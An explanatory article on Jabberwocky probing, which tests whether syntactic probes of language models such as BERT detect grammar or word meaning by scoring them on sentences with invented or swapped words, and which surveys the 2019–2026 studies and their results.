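# Jabberwocky probing: do syntactic probes detect syntax or meaning?

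## How syntactic probes work, and the doubts raised by 2020

Jabberwocky probing is a test of syntactic probes, which are small models trained to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal vectors. The tester gives the probe grammatical sentences filled with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", and measures how far its score falls. A large drop suggests that the probe relied on word meanings, which would make it poor evidence about syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell introduced the test in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), after researchers had for several years taken high probe scores as a sign that language models learn grammar on their own.

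### Vectors and trees

A language model such as BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a stack of layers. The vector for a word at a given layer is its representation, which has 1,024 numbers in BERT-large, the bigger of the two original versions. At layer 0, the representation reflects only the word and its position. At higher layers, it also reflects the surrounding words, so "bank" has different representations in "river bank" and "bank loan". The model trains on large amounts of text, mostly by guessing hidden words, without being given any grammar.

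Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, a set of links between pairs of words. In "The cat sleeps", one link joins the verb "sleeps" to its subject "cat", and another joins "cat" to its article "the". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" and "sleeps" are 1 apart, and "the" and "sleeps" are 2 apart. A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have annotated with dependency trees.

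Syntactic distance can be very different from distance in word order. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the first of the probes described below, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. The distances between all pairs of words also determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, since joining every pair at distance 1 reproduces it.

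### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used this correspondence to look for trees inside a model's vectors. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, a linear map that sends each representation h to a new vector Bh. The probe's predicted distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which means: subtract one representation from the other, apply B, and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. The language model stays frozen, and training changes only B. Gradient descent looks for the B that minimises

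Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d is the true syntactic distance from the treebank, s ranges over the training sentences, and |s| is the number of words in s. Long sentences contain far more pairs of words, so dividing by |s|² keeps them from dominating the sum.

Suppose B maps "the", "cat" and "sleeps" to the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The squared distance from "the" to "cat" is 1, from "cat" to "sleeps" is 1, and from "the" to "sleeps" is 1² + 1² = 2. These equal the syntactic distances, so this sentence adds nothing to the loss.

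Without squaring, the distance from "the" to "sleeps" would be about 1.41 instead of 2. If every link in a tree gets its own perpendicular direction, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them, whatever the shape of the tree. Ordinary distance can't match the number of links when a word has three or more neighbours, because that word would have to be at the midpoint of every pair of them at once. Hewitt and Manning themselves squared the distance because it gave better results.

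To turn distances into a parse, the experimenter computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start from any word and repeatedly attach the remaining word that is closest to any word already in the tree. If we start from "the", the nearest word is "cat", so "cat" attaches to "the". "Sleeps" is 1 away from "cat" and 2 away from "the", so it attaches to "cat", which gives the correct tree.

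Hewitt and Manning scored the probe in two ways. The undirected unlabeled attachment score, UUAS, is the percentage of correct links that the predicted tree recovers, ignoring their direction and type. The tree above gets both links and scores 100; had it joined "the" to "sleeps" instead of "cat", it would have scored 50. DSpr is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances. In the example both sets run 1, 1, 2, so the correlation is a perfect 1. (The published DSpr figures average over sentences of 5 to 50 words, so a three-word sentence would not enter them.)

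The training and test sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. The probe got these scores on BERT and on ELMo, a slightly older language model:

| What supplies the distances | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no vectors | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo layer 0 passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
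| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

BERT-large's 82.5 became the well-known score, but the baselines matter as much. The probe already scores 59.8 on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about how words combine. Training accounts for the remaining 22.7 points. Hewitt and Manning also found that B could map the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions with little loss, so the tree-like part of the space is small. A companion probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of its mapped vector, and identifies the sentence's root about 90% of the time on BERT-large. Distances alone don't give the direction or type of the links. The depths supply the direction, and *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) later set out to recover both.

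Hewitt and Manning took the scores as evidence that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the vectors. But they noted that their probe tests one strict hypothesis, that a linear map recovers all the pairwise distances, and they expected a deeper network to parse more accurately from the same vectors. According to the blog post, a probe can show whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form that the probe can extract, but not whether the model learned it.

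Later papers tended to drop the qualification. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell quote one from 2020 that credits Hewitt and Manning with finding "impressive degrees of syntactic structure" in such models, and another that cites a different probing study for BERT's "great abilities" to capture syntax. They note that the original papers made more reserved claims. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the structural probe among the evidence that models' activations "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists", before raising its own doubts about whether probes find abstract syntax.

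### The perceptron probe

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of a probe's score comes from the model and how much from the probe's design. It kept the matrix B and changed only the training loss, using one from a 2005 parser, the structured perceptron. The result is now called the perceptron probe. Its loss for a sentence is the total predicted distance along the links of the correct tree, minus the total along the links of the minimum spanning tree. When the two trees match, the loss is zero.

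In the earlier example, "The cat sleeps", a half-trained probe might put "the" and "cat" 3 apart, "cat" and "sleeps" 1 apart, and "the" and "sleeps" 2 apart. The correct tree then has a total length of 3 + 1 = 4. The minimum spanning tree wrongly links "the" to "sleeps" and has a total length of 2 + 1 = 3. The loss is the difference, 1. Training shrinks the distance between "the" and "cat" and stretches the distance between "the" and "sleeps" until the correct tree is the shortest.

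The perceptron probe's loss is easier to satisfy than Hewitt and Manning's because it only requires linked words to be near and unlinked words to be far. For example, in a chain of four words, the probe could place every linked pair at distance 1 and every other pair at distance 2. It would recover the tree perfectly, for a UUAS of 100, although the two end words should be 3 apart. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances over the six pairs would be about 0.95.

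Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. When the experimenters first converted each probe's distances into a tree, and then counted links along that tree to get new distances, the gap in DSpr all but vanished, to an average of 0.0006 in the perceptron probe's favour. (The model, layer and treebanks differ from those of 2019, so none of these scores can stand beside the 82.5.)

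Each probe did best on the measure closest to its own training loss, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues call unsurprising. But the English UUAS score differed by 11 points between probes that used the same vectors and the same number of parameters, which is a problem for anyone who treats UUAS as a measure of BERT's grammatical knowledge. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred UUAS, mostly because parsing researchers understand it well, and argued that a good syntactic probe looks a lot like an ordinary parser. One reviewer objected that the perceptron loss builds trees into the probe, so the probe can no longer show whether trees arose in the model on their own. The researchers replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, rewritten as tables of distances.

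### Two doubts about what a score means

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with control tasks. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, "cat" might get the label "adverb". For dependency links, each word is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Grammar can't help with these random assignments, so a probe succeeds only by recognising each word and memorising its label or rule. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

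On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did barely better on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, which cut selectivity to 4.5. For dependency links, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Accuracy and selectivity could also rank layers differently. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer relied partly on word identity.

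These results favour simple probes, which gives some support to the structural probe, although Hewitt and Liang did not test it. They do not show whether a probe detects grammar or meaning. A probe could read from the vectors that dogs bark and parks do not, and link "dogs" to "bark" for that reason. It would do well on real trees and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be excellent.

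Control tasks have had critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure based on description length as a replacement. Researchers still use the method, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as standard practice, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports it for every probe.

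The other doubt goes deeper, and comes from a group that overlaps with the inventors of the perceptron probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as the estimation of mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). This is the amount by which seeing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a grammatical property T. They then assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, which is mild, since vectors have a continuum of possible values and there are only countably many sentences. Under that assumption someone could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence S. Processing can never add information, so the vectors hold no more information about T than the sentence does. Working back from the vectors to the sentence is also processing, so the sentence holds no more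 than the vectors. The two amounts are therefore equal:

I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

The proof does not require BERT to have learned anything, so it also applies to an untrained network, provided that the network gives different inputs different representations. If "encodes syntax" means "contains information about syntax", every such model encodes it equally and no experiment is necessary. On this view, Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the structure, and they recommended the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also objected to penalising probes for memorising, since learning a language includes learning its words.

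In their experiments on eleven languages, context seemed to add little. Multilingual BERT supplied at most 12% more information about the type of a dependency link than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. It supplied more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the languages.

The way out, which Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, is to ask how easily the information can be used. Hewitt and Manning's linear map gives one definition of "easily", and under it BERT differs from a random network by those 22.7 points. Pimentel and colleagues knew of hardly any attempts to define ease of extraction rigorously and did not offer a definition themselves. Any definition would also have to specify what the probe is extracting, because information about which words plausibly go together may be just as easy to extract as information about grammar, and in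 ordinary text it often predicts the same links.

### Testing on nonsense

Linguists have a much older way to separate grammar from meaning. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky gave the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical English. Its dependency tree is as clear as that of any sensible sentence, but knowledge of the world doesn't help anyone find it.

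Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, built a test of language models on this idea. They used no probe and looked only at the model's word predictions. After "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", a model should find "bark" likelier than "barks". *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) uses this example to explain that the model may be relying on meaning, since dogs bark and parks do not. Gulordava and colleagues therefore took treebank sentences and replaced every content word with a random real word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, leaving the function words alone. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". At least three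 words always came between the two that had to agree.

The models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard before BERT. In English their accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones, and in Italian from 92.1% to 85.5%. A simple model that uses only short runs of words scored 43.4% on the English nonsense. Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, whose accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%, nearly the same drop as the network's. Native speakers know Italian grammar, so a drop of that size doesn't show that a model lacks syntax. The English result is less reliable, because it rests on 41 original sentences and accuracy rose on nonsense in one of the two constructions. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a network tracks structure. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural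 networks* (2019), a review, notes the suggestion that networks may just copy the number of the first noun onto every verb.

In 2019, Kasai and Frank's *Jabberwocky Parsing* trained a leading dependency parser on the Penn Treebank and then blanked out word vectors at test time. The parser still received each word's correct part-of-speech tag, which a reader of Carroll has to work out from endings and word order. With no words blanked, it gave 92.3% of words both the right governing word and the right type of link. That figure fell to 39.1% when every word was blanked and to 82.1% when only the content words were, which is closer to the poem.

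This fall in accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, because removing words can make a sentence ambiguous. In "she saw the man with the telescope", nobody can tell who has the telescope once "saw", "man" and "telescope" are gone. Kasai and Frank therefore trained a second parser on the tags alone, and it reached 85.4%. The ordinary parser could not match this with content words blanked, even though it still had the function words, so it had come to depend on words it did not strictly need. Hiding a random 20% of words during training raised accuracy with every word blanked from 39.1% to 82.7%, without reducing accuracy on normal text.

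They also tried Gulordava's method of swapping in real words, but noted that a random verb may not fit its slot, as when "stays" takes an object in "it stays the shuttle". The parser made many of its mistakes on objects. Blanks avoid the misleading cues that real words bring, but BERT's representations would not ordinarily contain blanks. In 2021, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied the test to probes, using invented words instead.

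## The 2021 experiment with invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on ordinary sentences and on copies in which invented words replaced many of the real ones. The copies have the same word order, function words and dependency trees, so a probe that extracts only grammar from the vectors should score the same on both sets.

Researchers already knew that BERT's vectors make parsers more accurate, but probing papers make the scientific claim that a model has learned syntax. In Chomsky's tradition, grammaticality is by definition separate from meaning, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that no probing study had tested the claim while keeping the two separate. They did not object to parsers that use meaning, because a parser only has to be accurate on real text.

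### Building the sentences

The invented words come from the ARC Nonword Database, a collection of 358,534 one-syllable strings that look like English. Gaurav Kharkwal had filtered the collection for a 2014 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University and checked by hand that the remaining words were plausible. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wrote rules to inflect the words in Kharkwal's selection as if they were regular English, which gave 1,361 different words. Some of these can have more than one grammatical role (a form in "-s" can be a plural noun or a third-person verb), and counting each role separately gives 2,377.

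The sentences come from the test portion of the English Web Treebank (EWT). The researchers replaced words with randomly chosen invented ones wherever they had a match with the same detailed part-of-speech annotation, such as "plural noun" or "present participle". In their published example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". A reader can work out the five links in this sentence's tree without knowing what the invented words mean. "Povicated" links to "I", "briticists" and "much", "briticists" links to "your", and "much" links to "very".

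The example doesn't quite fit the description of the method. "Povicated" is in the past tense, which is missing from Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's list of replaceable forms: singular and plural nouns, infinitives, present-tense verbs, present participles, and adjectives and adverbs with their comparatives and superlatives. Both invented words also have several syllables. The actual word list was probably broader than described.

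The experiment keeps function words such as "I" and "your". It also keeps irregular forms, because the rules produce only regular ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not report what share of the words they replaced. In the example, two of the six words are invented, but four of the five links involve an invented word. Without the overall share, it is hard to compare the results with those of Kasai and Frank, who blanked out every content word, or to say how large a fall to expect.

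### Models and baselines

The experiment used the "large" versions of three language models: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word depends only on that word and the ones before it.

After removing sentences whose words they could not align with the models' tokens, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had 9,444 sentences for training, 1,400 for choosing settings and 1,398 for testing. They trained probes on every fourth layer and kept the layer with the lowest loss on the 1,400 sentences for choosing settings. Both these and the training sentences were ordinary, so neither the training nor the choice of layer favoured a probe that could handle nonsense.

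They compared the models with four baselines. Two of these ignore the words entirely and so score the same on both test sets:

- Path links each word to the next one, like the first row of Hewitt and Manning's table. In the example it finds "I–povicated", "your–briticists" and "very–much", three of the five links, for a UUAS of 60.
- Majority depends only on the length of the sentence. For six-word sentences, it counts how often each pair of positions is linked in the training trees, and builds the tree with the highest total count. Every six-word test sentence then gets that same tree. Sentences of more than 40 words are too rare for this, so they get the Path tree instead.

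For the other two, they trained the probes as usual, but on vectors that contain no information about the surrounding words. One set comes from layer 0 of each model. The other, called Fast+Pos, joins a word's fastText vector to BERT's vector for its position in the sentence. A probe can still do fairly well with these, for example by learning that "your" usually links to a word just after it. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that these vectors encode nothing about syntax, so a language model has to beat them by some margin before its score means much.

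### The scores

The researchers scored each probe only on the measure closest to its training loss, which is UUAS for the perceptron probe and DSpr for the structural probe. Both probes did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences with all three language models.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. All three still beat every baseline. On the nonsense sentences, BERT had a large lead of 20.4 points over Fast+Pos, even though these sentences were meant to remove the probe's cues from meaning.

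The structural probe gave a bleaker picture, in which the models' leads over the Majority baseline were small to begin with:

| Model | DSpr lead, ordinary sentences | DSpr lead, Jabberwocky sentences | Reduction in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the Jabberwocky sentences, below Path at 0.584. The gap of 0.004 is too small to draw conclusions from, especially as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't estimate how much the scores would vary with a different random choice of invented words. But GPT-2 clearly did badly, since it only tied with Path, which just links each word to the next.

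The 53% in the paper's abstract is the drop in BERT's lead over the Majority baseline, not the drop in its score. BERT's score fell by 0.041 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Majority scores the same on both test sets, so BERT's lead shrank by the same amount. The percentage is large because the original lead was small. If the baseline had scored 0.1 lower, the same fall would have reduced the lead by only 23%.

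BERT's small lead on DSpr is arguably the more surprising result. On ordinary sentences, a tree that depends only on sentence length scores within 0.078 of BERT. One likely reason is that DSpr covers every pair of words, and words at opposite ends of a sentence tend to be far apart in the tree whatever the words are. In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs are linked. UUAS measures only the links, which may be why BERT has a larger lead on it, although the two probes also differ in their training.

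### What Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning. They wrote that because the probes do not isolate syntax, nobody should cite them to support claims about syntax. They said only that earlier work may have overestimated BERT's abilities, not that BERT lacks syntax.

They were cautious because the probe itself may cause the drop in score. Suppose some directions in BERT's vectors carry only grammar, while others carry information about which words plausibly go together, such as that people enjoy presentations. Both help predict links in ordinary text, so training builds both into the matrix B. When the test sentence contains invented words such as "briticists", the second kind of information is missing or misleading. The probe's score then falls, even if the grammatical directions still encode grammar equally well.

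A probe trained on nonsense would have no reason to use the second kind. If its score then recovered, BERT would have already encoded the syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore said that a fair test of the model would require training the probe on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but they did not have enough invented words. They suggested that others build artificial treebanks for this.

They also argued that even a near-perfect score on nonsense would not show a deep understanding of syntax, because the probes predict such a simplified version of it. By Cayley's formula, n words can form nⁿ⁻² different trees if we ignore the direction and type of the links. For five words that is 5³ = 125. In a full dependency tree, one of the five words is the root, which fixes the direction of every link, and each of the four links has one of 36 types. The number of possible trees is then

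5 × 125 × 36⁴ = 1,049,760,000

or just over a billion. With only 125 options, guessing goes a long way. A tree picked at random contains four of the ten possible pairs, so on average it gets 40% of the links right. Real trees are also far from evenly distributed, and the Majority baseline exploits this.

The argument is weaker for longer sentences. Twenty words can form about 2.6 × 10²³ trees even without directions or types, and a random tree gets only 10% of the links right on average. For these sentences, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell raise a more serious worry, which is that one overall score can hide errors on a few hard links when most links are easy. Any method will link the adjacent words "your" and "briticists", but linking "povicated" to "much" takes some grasp of the sentence.

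### Are the words too strange?

The probe's score may have fallen because the invented words are unfamiliar, not because they lack meaning. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, by Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), used real words in its nonsense sentences partly for this reason, since the language model has already learned how those words behave grammatically.

Some of what a model learns about a word is syntactic. English speakers, for example, know that "enjoy" needs an object, but they can't know whether "povicate" does. Invented words remove this knowledge along with the meaning, so some of the 15.4 points may reflect lost syntactic knowledge. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism of earlier nonsense corpora, including the 2021 one. They argue that these corpora do not control which objects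 and other dependents a verb takes, and so cannot guarantee grammatical sentences.

The experiment also doesn't estimate the best score possible on these sentences. A parser trained only on part-of-speech tags, like Kasai and Frank's, would show how much of the drop in performance was avoidable.

Invented words also pose a more technical problem, because language models have a fixed vocabulary and split any word outside it into fragments, each with its own vector. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o, a much later model than BERT. GPT-4o splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps a real Italian ending intact, but it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is useful.

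The probe needs one vector per word, so the experimenter has to choose one fragment's vector or combine them. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors, while Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first. If a model split "povicated" into "po", "vic" and "ated", the probe would receive the vector for "po" but not the one for "ated", which contains the ending that marks the word as a verb.

How much this matters depends on the model. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so their vector for "po" can reflect the "ated" that follows. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it computes the vector for "po" before it reaches the ending. This could explain part of GPT-2's poor result, but that is an inference, since Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not test other ways of handling fragments.

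Results on ordinary words suggest that the method used to get one vector from a word's fragments can affect a probe's accuracy. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared nine such methods in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*. A small probe on multilingual BERT identified the form of English verbs, such as finite or infinitive, with 83.7% accuracy from the first fragment, 91.2% from the last and 89.7% from the average. In Finnish, where word endings carry much more grammar, accuracy on the case of nouns was 33.0% from the first fragment and 90.7% from the last. Multilingual BERT splits only 14.3% of ordinary English words. It would presumably split most invented ones, so a poor choice of method could reduce accuracy more in a Jabberwocky sentence.

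But the choice made almost no difference for tagging English parts of speech (95.5% with the first fragment, 95.7% with the last). Ács and colleagues also found that the gap between first and last narrows in higher layers, and they cite two parsing studies in which the choice did not matter. A probe for dependency links probably needs evidence that "povicated" is a verb more than evidence of its tense.

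The problem can't explain BERT's 20.4-point lead either. FastText builds a word's vector from short runs of its letters, so it can take account of an invented word's ending. If Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used it this way, the fragment problem hurt BERT but not the Fast+Pos baseline, and BERT still won easily. Rerunning the experiment with averaged fragments would take little work and would show how much of the 15.4-point fall came from this choice.

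### Do invented words remove the meaning?

The experiment also assumes that replacing words with invented ones removes a sentence's meaning, but some meaning can remain. In "I povicated your briticists very much", most readers would guess that "povicated" means something like "enjoyed" or "liked", because few verbs fit with the real words around it.

Recent language models can do this well. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report that a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". They also gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scrambled sports story on the day it was published, so it could not have been in the training data. The numbers were left in, which helped the model recover the detail that a footballer had made 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it got both teams wrong.

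Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested this systematically. They took 150 passages of podcast speech, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They replaced the content words with strings from the same ARC database and kept the original suffixes, function words, punctuation and numerals. Each invented word stood for the same real word throughout a passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then translated the passages into normal English.

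Lupyan and Yang scored each translation by using another model to turn it and the original into vectors, then measuring how similar the vectors were. Similarity averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99 across passages. A vague translation could score well just by sounding like a screenplay, so they also compared each translation with a random original from the same genre, which gave 0.43. The translations therefore recovered a good deal of specific content, though the measure is crude. Lupyan and Yang say a middling score can mean the right gist with wrong details or, more rarely, the reverse.

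The best score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. Memorization does not explain the other scores. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished student texts averaged 0.61, but the difference was not statistically reliable. When Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with "BLANK" and kept only its suffix, the average score did not fall. The model evidently got the meaning from the function words, suffixes and word order, which are what the 2021 corpus leaves in place.

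If BERT does the same to any extent, the probe could still use meaning on the Jabberwocky sentences. The 15.4-point fall would then understate how much the probe relies on meaning, and the 20.4-point lead would not come from syntax alone.

BERT probably can't do this nearly as well. Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, succeeded. Instruction-tuned models without reasoning did badly, and base models, which have only been trained to predict text, could not do it at all. BERT is a base model and far smaller than GPT-5.1. The probe also reads BERT's vectors after a single pass through part of the network, so BERT can't work through the problem at length. And the 2021 test used separate sentences, whereas GPT-5.1 had whole passages and did better with more context.

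But a base model may fail to translate a passage because it does not follow instructions, even if its vectors contain some hint of the meaning. BERT learned mostly by guessing hidden words, which is close to the "BLANK" version of the task. It could plausibly represent "povicated" as something like "enjoyed" without being able to produce a translation. GPT-5.1's translations can't show whether it does, because that depends on what BERT's vectors contain.

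## Repeating the test with real words and artificial grammars, 2022 to 2025

Invented words are both meaningless and unfamiliar to a language model, so it is unclear which property lowered the probes' scores in 2021. Most later studies made their nonsense from real words instead, and one trained new language models on text from an artificial grammar. The results are hard to reconcile, since real-word nonsense lowered a probe's score by about 4 points in one study and 24 in another.

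### Training the probe on nonsense

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to train probes on nonsense as well as test them on it, but they had too few invented words. In 2022, Arps and colleagues trained probes on nonsense made from real words in the Penn Treebank.

Their probe identified phrases instead of links between words. In "The cat sleeps", "the" and "cat" form a noun phrase, which combines with "sleeps" to form the sentence. The probe takes the vectors for two words and classifies the smallest phrase that contains both as one of 28 types. The correct answer for "the" and "cat" is a noun phrase, and for "the" and "sleeps" it is a sentence.

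To make the nonsense, Arps and colleagues recorded each word's part of speech and the types of its grammatical links to the word that governs it and the words it governs. They then replaced either a third or two thirds of the words with others that matched on all of these. With two thirds replaced, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". They replaced function words too, so "is" became "s".

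RoBERTa's vectors gave these results:

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Accuracy | Lead over a randomised BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 84.4 | 26.5 |
| A third replaced | A third replaced | 78.9 | 26.2 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 73.7 | 25.2 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary | 78.6 | 29.5 |

The randomised BERT keeps BERT's layer-0 word vectors but has random weights everywhere else, so it has learned nothing about how words combine. Subtracting the leads shows that its accuracy fell from 57.9 on ordinary text to 48.5 on nonsense, a loss of 9.4 points, against 10.7 for RoBERTa. So the nonsense was harder even for a network that had learned nothing about context, and what RoBERTa had learned about context helped nearly as much on nonsense as on ordinary text. Selectivity, the gap between scores on the real task and on one with random labels, also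 stayed high on nonsense, at 56.2 against 59.9 on ordinary text.

RoBERTa's lead held up less well on a second task, in which the probe marked where phrases begin and end, shrinking from 27.3 points to 21.2. Arps and colleagues also rebuilt whole trees of phrases and scored them by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 82.6 to 72.8, and its lead from 31.2 to 28.1.

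The last row of the table is the most relevant to the 2021 dispute. A probe trained on the heavier nonsense gains little from learning which words plausibly go together, yet it scored 78.6 on ordinary sentences, only 5.8 points below the probe trained on ordinary text. Errors in the nonsense probably account for some of that gap, so if the nonsense-trained probe did not use meaning, meaning may have contributed less than 5.8 points.

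Arps and colleagues were not certain that training probes on nonsense stopped them from relying on meaning. The probes still did worse on nonsense than on ordinary text, which the researchers said might be because they still relied on meaning or because some of the nonsense sentences were ungrammatical. The researchers also never trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on nonsense, as in the 2021 design, so their results don't show how much training on nonsense helped.

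They nevertheless concluded that the models do learn phrase structure, and that different neurons carry grammar and meaning. The evidence for separate neurons is weak. The probes trained on ordinary text and on the heavier nonsense shared only 20.7% of their most important 10% of neurons, but the probes trained on the two kinds of nonsense shared only 26.6%. A probe also did about as well with 20 to 30% of the neurons as with all of them, so which neurons rank highest may be largely arbitrary.

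### Text from an artificial grammar

Real words keep their meanings even in odd combinations. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem by training language models from scratch on meaningless text.

They generated the text from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules with probabilities. One rule might turn "sentence" into "noun phrase" plus "verb phrase", and another might turn "noun" into "cat" 1% of the time. A program starts with "sentence" and applies rules at random until only words remain. The sequence of rules also gives the sentence's correct syntax tree. In a simple grammar, the choice of verb doesn't depend on the subject, so "sleeps" is as likely to follow "the carpet" as "the cat".

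Zhao and colleagues derived their grammar from the Penn Treebank. It has about 1,600 categories, far more than the few dozen in the treebank's own annotation. Some of the grammar's categories could group words with related meanings, so the sentences it generates may not be quite as free of meaning as intended. The team generated 10 million sentences, averaging 25 words, and trained several versions of RoBERTa to guess hidden words in them.

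A linear probe on the standard 12-layer version reached an F1 of 71.3 on the generated text. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank instead, it reached 69.3. When they trained it on generated text and tested it on the treebank, it reached 64.3, although neither the language model nor the probe had trained on any real sentences. Probes on layer 0 scored below 41 in all three cases.

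Zhao and colleagues also give an estimate of the best possible score, which was missing from the 2021 experiment. A parser that knew the exact grammar scored only 81.6 on the generated text, because many sentences are ambiguous without meaning to help choose between parses. The probe's 71.3 is therefore only 10.3 points below the estimated maximum.

The low scores at layer 0 exaggerate the gain from later layers, though. The usual probe receives the vector for one word and a marker for the end of the sentence. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small neural probe the layer-0 vectors of three adjacent words, it scored 62.7 on the generated text. A neural probe with the usual input scored 73.7 from the model's best layer. Measured this way, the model's information about the wider sentence adds 11 points instead of more than 30. Zhao and colleagues point out that a probe can get a good F1 score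 from neighbouring words because most phrases in a tree are short and can often be found that way.

The paper also offers a reason why a model that only guesses words would learn about trees. An older parsing method, the Inside-Outside algorithm, computes the probability that a given stretch of a sentence forms a phrase. Zhao and colleagues proved that on text from such a grammar, no method can guess hidden words better than this algorithm. A neural probe could predict the algorithm's probabilities from the model's vectors, with a correlation of 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word ones.

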